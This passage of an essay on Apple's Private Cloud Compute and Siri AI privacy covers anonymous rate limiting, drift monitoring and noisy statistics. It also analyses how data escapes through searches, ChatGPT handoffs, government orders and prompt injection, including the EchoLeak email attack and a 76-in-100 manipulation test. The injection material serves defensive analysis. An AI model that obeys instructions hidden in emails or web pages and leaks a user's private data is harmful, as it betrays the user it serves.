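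Later drafts show that a service can at least count requests without being able to link them. The IETF's *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024) splits the information between two parties. One knows which client is asking and tracks the tokens already issued to it, while the other knows which service the token is for and that service's limit.

IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026) describes a credential that a device can turn into a fixed number of unlinkable tokens. If the number is 100, the service can accept 100 requests from one phone but can't tell that they came from the same phone, and the phone can't produce a valid 101st token. With this design, Apple could enforce a daily limit without a pseudonym that lasts for days.

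Neither design identifies a harmful request, so neither would stop the former partner. Cryptographers have proposed more complex credentials for blocking abusive users. A service puts a ticket from each abusive session on a blocklist, and every user then proves that none of those tickets is theirs, without revealing which sessions were theirs. The service could then refuse the former partner and still serve the woman.

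Such a credential would let a service ban a person without tracking everything that person does. But the proof takes more computation as the blocklist grows, which could be a problem for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The node would still have to report that someone had made a forbidden request, and anyone the filter wrongly flagged would still have trouble appealing.

### Noticing that answers have become worse

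A model can get worse at its job even if nobody changes it, because the questions people ask may no longer match its training data. Engineers call this distribution drift. Suppose a drug company introduces a new sedative after Apple has trained PCC's model. People ask about the new drug, and the model answers as though they meant an older one with a similar name.

Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that PCC's restricted logs might prevent Apple from detecting drift. The firm expected most of the metrics to help engineers keep the servers running but reveal little about whether the answers were right. The logs that Selmanaj later redirected were consistent with that expectation, recording details such as the type of task and the time taken.

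Metrics like these would reveal some failures. For example, a sudden increase in the reasoning loops that Dittmar's team encountered would probably show up in the timings. But the timings would not reveal a confident wrong answer about a sedative, because it takes no longer to produce than a right one.

Outsiders can do some of the monitoring. Dittmar and colleagues repeated selected questions during their tests and got the same results throughout, although Apple had announced a new model in January 2026. Repeating questions is a good way to detect a change in the model, but it doesn't detect changes in what users ask. Apple's testers could add questions about new drugs, but they would have to guess what people want to know.

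The Apple engineer who discussed the filters also invited developers to submit prompts that had been wrongly blocked, saying this would help "identify blind-spots we might have in our guardrail evaluations". In a later thread on Apple's developer forum, developers found a problem without anyone needing to record users' conversations. One reported that the test version of iOS 27 refused prompts from a health app, and filed a report with the full text. Another replied that a journaling app had the same trouble on iOS 27 but worked perfectly on iOS 26.

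Volunteered reports, however, are far more likely to be about excessive caution than carelessness. Developers notice when a model refuses a reasonable question, and it annoys them enough to complain. A dangerous answer that sounds right may not bother anyone until it does harm, and the person harmed may be unable to report it. If Apple relied mainly on such reports, it might loosen its filters more than it should.

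The woman could supply better evidence if her phone kept the exchange. If she could press a button to send that one conversation to Apple, engineers could investigate the answer about the sedative without storing anyone else's conversations. PCC could make her report more reliable by signing each answer together with a record of which model version produced it, so that Apple couldn't dispute the model's output. But she might not want that proof to exist if her former partner's lawyer could demand it in a custody case.

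### Statistics without conversations

Google's white paper on Private AI Compute, its counterpart to PCC, describes a way to learn about many conversations without reading any of them. When a service built on Private AI Compute needs usage statistics, Google uses confidential federated analytics, in which open-source software inside protected hardware processes the individual records and releases only anonymous totals. Outsiders can check the software's privacy properties.

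Google cites differential privacy as one way it protects the totals. The software adds a small random number to each total, which makes it hard to tell from the published figure whether a particular person's record contributed to it. A number called ε ("epsilon") sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72.

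A weekly count could cover people whom the model told to combine a sedative with an opioid, with each person counted at most once. With ε set to 1, a common method adds random noise that falls between −5 and 5 more than 99% of the time. If a model update raised the true count from 40 to 400, the published figure might be 397 or 402, and engineers would immediately see that something was wrong. If the woman were the only person affected, the published figure might be 2 or −1, and engineers could not tell from it whether she had been counted.

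Aggregate statistics with noise added for privacy could detect a common failure but would be almost useless against a single offender, because the noise that protects each user's privacy also hides a malicious user. Engineers also have to decide in advance what to count. Software that can recognize a dangerous answer well enough to count it could usually have blocked it. The statistics would therefore be most useful with a slow, expensive checker that examines a small random sample of answers, or with indirect signs of trouble such as users repeatedly rewording a question.

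Compiling statistics on PCC servers would also conflict with Apple's promise that they use personal data only to fulfill the user's request. Apple could avoid this by doing the work on phones, which already have both the question and the answer. It described a similar method in April 2025 for Genmoji, its custom emoji. Phones whose owners had agreed to share analytics sent deliberately noisy signals about which phrases they had used, so Apple could identify popular requests but not rare ones.

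Google's controls on individual users resemble Apple's. A separate server checks the device, enforces rate limits and issues an anonymous token, so the request never includes the user's identity. The white paper also describes software that looks for attacks on Google's systems, but it sets out no procedure for dealing with users who ask for harmful help.

Meta's Private Processing is a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that a Trail of Bits review found a mistake in the system's use of OHTTP that could have let someone identify users. The reviewers treated this as a flaw to fix, whereas ordinary chatbot companies routinely identify their users and rely on this to suspend them. Meta may have other ways to deal with misuse, but public discussion of the system has focused on keeping requests secret.

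### Should an assistant report to its maker?

OpenPCC's developers, who are building an open standard for private AI servers, argue in a post introducing it on the Cloud Security Alliance's website that companies eventually break contractual promises and that names can never be completely removed from prompts. They conclude that the only way a provider can guarantee that nobody will subpoena, steal or leak a user's prompts is not to store them.

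Defenders can also compare the assistant with software on the user's own computer. A word processor doesn't send its maker the contents of a letter, even a threatening one. According to a reply in the Apple forum thread *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, Apple "does not log input or output" when an app uses the phone's model. If the woman asked that model about her sedative, Apple would have no record of the question, and few people would call that a failure of oversight. On this view, Apple shouldn't get to see her request merely because her phone had too little memory to answer it.

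Privacy can also make people safer. A woman who fears that her drinking will come up in court may not ask an AI service about it if the service keeps records, and the service then can't help her.

The comparison with a word processor is limited, because an AI assistant can give medical advice and users can get it to explain how to drug someone. Apple also chooses the server's model and can change it for everyone overnight, so a single mistake could harm thousands of people before anyone connected the cases. A company without records could deny responsibility more easily, although an injured user could still show what the assistant told her if her phone kept a copy.

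On the woman's own question, the defenders have the better argument. She is the person at risk, and her phone already holds evidence that her doses are rising, with more context than Apple would find in a chat history. Software on the phone could check for the pattern and warn her the same night. Without server records, Apple's staff would lose the chance to discover the mistake on their own and correct it for the next person, though volunteered reports and noisy statistics could restore part of that.

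The former partner's question is harder because the person at risk doesn't control the phone. She can't consent to Apple keeping no record of the exchange or volunteer a copy of it, and his phone isn't designed to protect her. If she were poisoned, the police might find the exchange on his phone, but Apple would have nothing to give them. It also would have had no pattern of refusals that could have led it to cut him off beforehand.

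How much the missing records matter depends on how much the assistant adds to what a malicious user could already do. He could search the web, or run an open model on his own computer with no filters and no records. As long as PCC's model offers little beyond those, keeping records of everyone's private questions to catch him seems unjustified. Records would be easier to justify if the model became much more capable than anything he could run himself, particularly if it could carry out a plan as well as describe one. Until then, Apple could make the server refuse more readily when a request threatens someone other than the user, and accept that it will sometimes turn away a worried nurse or a crime novelist.

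## How private data can still escape after private processing

The guarantees of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) cover a user's question from the moment their phone encrypts it until the PCC node returns an answer and deletes its copy. But Apple rebuilt Siri to search the web and act in other apps, which can send the user's information to people and companies outside PCC.

The day after Apple announced the new assistant, Matthew Green argued in *The future of Siri* (2026) that once an assistant can take actions, the company running the server is only a small part of what threatens a user's privacy. He found Apple's account of the Google servers a bit vague, but he accepts that PCC can probably keep Apple and Google from reading what it processes.

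### A business dinner for six

In Green's example, a user asks the assistant to arrange a business dinner for six people. One guest, Mike, is severely allergic to Szechuan peppercorn, which the user has mentioned in an old message or note. The user's messages also reveal that Mike is having an affair. The dinner takes four steps:

| Step | What the assistant uses | Who receives information |
|---|---|---|
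| Find a date | Messages about when each guest is free | Only the phone and the PCC node |
| Choose a kind of restaurant | Mike's allergy and the guests' locations | Only the phone and the PCC node, unless the assistant looks up menus |
| Find a free table | The date, area, number of guests and foods to avoid | A search engine or outside AI model, which gets whatever the assistant puts in the query |
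| Book it and invite people | The user's name and the guest list | The restaurant and the guests, who get whatever the assistant writes to them |

PCC protects the first two steps well. Green compares an assistant limited to those steps to an employee locked in a windowless room without a phone, who can't leak anything but isn't very useful. From the third step on, privacy depends on the assistant's judgment about what to include.

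A careful assistant would search only for a table for six on Thursday at a restaurant that doesn't serve Szechuan food. Green worries about an assistant that collects thirty facts about the guests and sends them all to a more powerful outside model. A developer might well build it that way because the outside model would probably give a better recommendation. Those facts might include Mike's affair, in case it matters for the seating. Another company would then have that information, even though PCC had deleted its own copy as promised.

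Apple's own demonstration in June 2026 was similar. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes how Siri planned a party for a World Cup match, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, and drafted an invitation, including the menu, to send to a group chat. Few people would mind their friends learning about the cookies, but the assistant had to decide that this detail was fit to share.

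The same problem affects the woman with the sedative. Suppose that at two in the morning she asks Siri to find someone she can call about her dose. A search for "24-hour pharmacy near me" reveals very little. Adding the names of both drugs and the amount of wine she drank makes the search more likely to find the warning she needs, but it also reveals much of what PCC was protecting. Private escalation was supposed to remove this conflict between privacy and safety, but the conflict returns when the assistant has to write a search query.

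### The company that receives the searches

The first of the three adversaries Green discusses is the company that designs the assistant or receives its searches. Technology companies would like to use people's private conversations to target advertising, but users don't want them reading those conversations. An assistant has to read them to do its job, and then turns what it learns into searches. If the same company designs the assistant and owns the search engine, it can profit from an assistant that puts slightly more personal information into each query than the task requires.

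For ordinary web lookups, Siri may send Apple all or part of the request, and Apple may store what it receives, according to Apple's *Search & Privacy*. Apple can use stored searches to fine-tune its search models. So if Siri has to search the web, Apple could keep part of the woman's question, even though PCC keeps none of it.

Apple reduces the risk by labeling searches with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account. It also says it doesn't receive search results that show files or content on the device. But in that statement, Apple sets no clear limit on which facts from those files Siri may use when it writes a query.

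Users can ask Apple not to store their searches for use in improving its search service, but Apple still stores searches made through Siri if a separate setting for improving Siri is on. To prevent both kinds of storage, users have to know about both settings.

This matters more now that Siri is merged with the iPhone's search screen. Klosowski (2026) points out in the Electronic Frontier Foundation guide *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that someone who pulls down on the screen to look for an app or contact now also invokes Siri.

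There is no evidence that Apple makes Siri reveal more than it needs to. Apple promises in its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* terms never to sell Siri transcripts or use them to build marketing profiles. Those terms date from February 2026, before Siri AI, and they allow Apple to keep transcripts for up to two years. Apple designed PCC to replace policy promises like these with technical limits.

Green argues that no cryptographic tool can protect a user from an assistant instructed to upload her data. That is true, but cryptography can sometimes hide a query from the company that answers it. Private information retrieval, for example, lets a phone fetch a database entry without revealing which one. Apple already uses it to find ready-made custom emoji and for some image lookups. Apple doesn't claim to use it for Siri's general web searches, and says it receives those requests.

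### Handing a request to ChatGPT

Siri can also pass a request to ChatGPT, which runs on servers outside PCC. Apple sets out the process in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025:

1. The user turns on the ChatGPT extension, which is off by default.
2. If she asks for ChatGPT by name, Siri sends the request straight to it.
3. Otherwise, Siri judges whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer and asks her before sending anything. She can turn this question off.

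OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, receives the request and any attachments, along with details such as device type, language and time zone. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on their approximate location.

If she hasn't connected a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not store the request or train models on it, though Apple's terms allow storage if the law requires it. If she has connected one, OpenAI may save the conversation and use it for training, depending on her settings. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* explains that she can turn off training.

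| Where the request goes | What the recipient may keep | What protects the user |
|---|---|---|
| PCC | Nothing of its content | Software that the phone checks and researchers can inspect |
| Apple's search service | All or part of the request, without her account name | Apple's terms and her settings |
| ChatGPT without an account | Nothing, unless the law requires it | OpenAI's obligations under the terms |
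| ChatGPT with an account | The request, attachments and conversation history | OpenAI's policies and her settings |
| Another company's app | Whatever that company's terms allow | That company's terms |

PCC's guarantees apply only to the first row. The phone does not check ChatGPT's software against Apple's transparency log, and outside researchers can't download that software to see whether it deletes requests.

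Siri asks users for permission before sending a request to ChatGPT but not before sending one to PCC, so they have more control over ChatGPT in that respect. The prompt is less useful to someone who connected a ChatGPT account months ago and has forgotten that OpenAI may now keep what she sends.

Apple may also let users send requests to other companies' models. Shortly before Apple's June 2026 conference, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) described a plan to let users choose among several AI services. Apple gave no details at the conference, according to Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*. Apple's September privacy notice refers to "Apple Intelligence Extensions" in the plural without naming them. According to the notice, the report users can export will list requests sent to these extensions and to PCC.

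### Strangers who write to the assistant

Green's second adversary is anyone who can put text where the assistant will read it. Language models follow instructions written in ordinary words, and they can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in an email or web page the user asked them to read. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in such material.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes when this becomes most dangerous. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, argues that an attacker can steal a user's data if an assistant combines three things:

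- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker might have written;
- a way to send information out.

An assistant that lacks any one of the three is much safer. If it can't read private data, there is none for an attacker to steal, and if it can't send anything, the attacker can't collect what it reads. Useful personal assistants tend to have all three, and Green calls assistants like Apple's a nightmare case.

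In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak data without the user clicking on anything. Scientific American reports that Microsoft fixed it before anyone was known to have used it.

PCC can't prevent this kind of theft, because it can happen even when every part of PCC works as promised. The node would run approved software, the model would misread an email and propose an action, and the node would delete the request. The phone would then carry out the action.

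Prompt injection also bypasses non-targetability. The woman's former partner doesn't need to compromise any PCC nodes, because he knows her email address and can use it to send text to her assistant.

### Apple's protections and the tests so far

Apple acknowledges the danger. In Apple's *Secure your app*, a session for developers from June 2026, its engineers cite Willison's three conditions and call prompt injection an active area of research. They describe four protections and say Apple used some of them in designing Siri AI:

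- **Confirmation.** Before Siri runs an action in an app, the system estimates the risk from what the action can do and what is happening at the time. It asks the user to approve high-risk actions, which could include deleting photos or sending data out.
- **Unlocking.** Siri works on a locked phone, so sensitive actions can require the user to unlock it first.
- **Marking.** Software can label outside text as untrusted before the model reads it. The model may still obey the text.
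- **Redaction.** Software can remove sensitive details before the model sees them, so that the model can't reveal them.

The first two are stronger because ordinary software enforces them, so a model that has been fooled can't skip them. Confirmation still depends on the system judging the risk correctly and on the user reading what she approves. She would probably notice a message addressed to her former partner, but she could more easily miss a sentence in a message to her sister that should have stayed private.

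Redaction has the same drawback here as in routing, since the model can't warn her about drugs whose names it can't see.

Apple has also limited what Siri reads by not letting it open links that users paste in. KNTS's *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly* reports that in a test version of iOS 27, Apple instructed Siri AI to refuse requests to summarize pasted links, which it already couldn't open. Not opening links reduces Siri's exposure to text from strangers, though Apple has not given that as the reason, and such text can still reach Siri through emails and messages.

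Willison doubts that filters can solve the problem. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security. If an attacker sent a malicious email to a million people, such a filter would still let 50,000 copies through.

The independent evidence from 2026 concerns Apple's earlier on-device AI model. Fox News reports that a team at RSAC Research manipulated the model in 76 of 100 tests. The team told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its defenses in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. AppleInsider found no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack, and noted that Apple had not published details of its changes.

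That success rate is high, but to steal data, an attacker would also need an assistant with access to the data and a way to send it out, and Apple's confirmation step might stop the theft. The result also doesn't show how well the rebuilt Siri resists manipulation, because Apple has since changed the models and their protections.

No independent security test of the released Siri AI appears to be public. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests on it, but he was testing what it could do, not whether a stranger could hijack it.

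Apple warns about the danger more strongly when it discusses competitors. Its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) warns that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple uses this to explain why it won't give rival assistants the direct access to iPhones that it says European regulators require. It proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would let rivals use the same features as Siri, but says the European Commission rejected its proposals. Apple is right that controls between an assistant and a user's apps help. But Siri faces the same kind of attack, and outsiders have not yet shown that its controls are good enough.

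### Governments that want reports on users

Green's third adversary is the user's own government. An assistant that can read someone's messages and send its own could recognize signs of a crime and report them. Green notes that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies. A company could therefore choose to look for crimes and pass serious cases to the police. In 2021, Apple proposed a similar system to check users' photos for child sexual abuse material, but later abandoned the plan.

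Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or maintain the means to provide data when the authorities have a warrant. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself, and the company may not reveal the notice without the government's permission. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain after press reports that it had received such a notice.

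Suppose Britain ordered Apple to make PCC nodes copy requests that mention certain crimes. Apple could stay silent about the notice, but the transparency log would still show a new release, and researchers could look for the copying code once Apple published the software. If the notice also barred publication, they would see a log entry with no matching published software. Willison (2024) found the combination of this openness about future changes and the technical guarantees the most impressive part of PCC's design.

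An order to Google alone would not let Google substitute its own server software. Apple's devices are allowed to communicate only with software that Apple has signed, according to Sebastien Marineau-Mes, an Apple executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

The log and the published programs would make a secret change to the server risky, but a government would have other options:

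- **It could act openly.** If a law required the server to report crimes, Apple could list a program that complied, and phones would accept it. The log would provide evidence of the change but wouldn't stop it.
- **It could order a change to the phone.** PCC's log doesn't cover the phone's software, which decides when to contact a server and carries out Siri's actions.
- **It could order a change to the model.** Green thinks the difference between a helpful assistant and a government spy is mostly a matter of instructions, perhaps with some extra training. A retrained model would have a new measurement, but researchers would struggle to tell what Apple had trained it to do.
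- **It could ask for records outside PCC.** These might include searches that Apple has stored or conversations in a ChatGPT account. Apple's searches would be harder to connect to a person because they carry no account name.

There is no public evidence that any government has ordered Apple to make Siri report on its users. Green argues that private processing would not prevent such reporting, and he is right that the remaining protection comes mostly from law, politics and companies' willingness to resist.

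### Would an assistant on the phone leak less?

Most of these leaks would also affect an assistant whose model ran entirely on the phone, if the phone was online and the assistant could search and send messages.

| Way for data to escape | Model on the phone | Model on PCC |
|---|---|---|
| A search query includes private facts | Yes | Yes |
| A message or booking reveals too much | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger's text manipulates the assistant | Yes | Yes |
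| The user passes the request to an outside model | Yes | Yes |
| A government orders a change to the phone | Yes | Yes |
| Someone compromises the server, or a government orders a change to it | No | Yes |

Only the last row is a reason to prefer the phone's model. In some of the other rows, the phone might do worse. Apple's small model was not built for general knowledge, so it would need to search or ask ChatGPT more often. It might also be easier to fool than a stronger model, though nobody appears to have published a test comparing the two. Apple's 2021 plan to check photos would have matched them on the phone, so local processing doesn't rule out reporting to the authorities.

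PCC contributes to the problem indirectly. Apple assigns agentic tool use to its largest server model, so PCC helps the assistant do more on the user's behalf, and every new action is another way for data to get out. People may also give Siri access they would otherwise refuse because of PCC's reputation. Apple calls Siri "the world's most private digital assistant", and users could easily take that to cover everything Siri does with their data.

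Green's argument is therefore a strong objection to calling Siri AI private merely because PCC is. It counts only slightly against PCC itself, which does a narrower job and appears to do it well. The most effective remedy would be to limit what Siri can do, which has little to do with where the model runs. Green mentions that OpenAI introduced a "lockdown mode" in June 2026 that stops ChatGPT from searching the web, because a search might leak sensitive documents. If Apple let the woman ask about her notes in a mode where Siri could read but not search the web, send messages or use other apps, a malicious email might still spoil the answer, but her notes could not easily reach anyone else.
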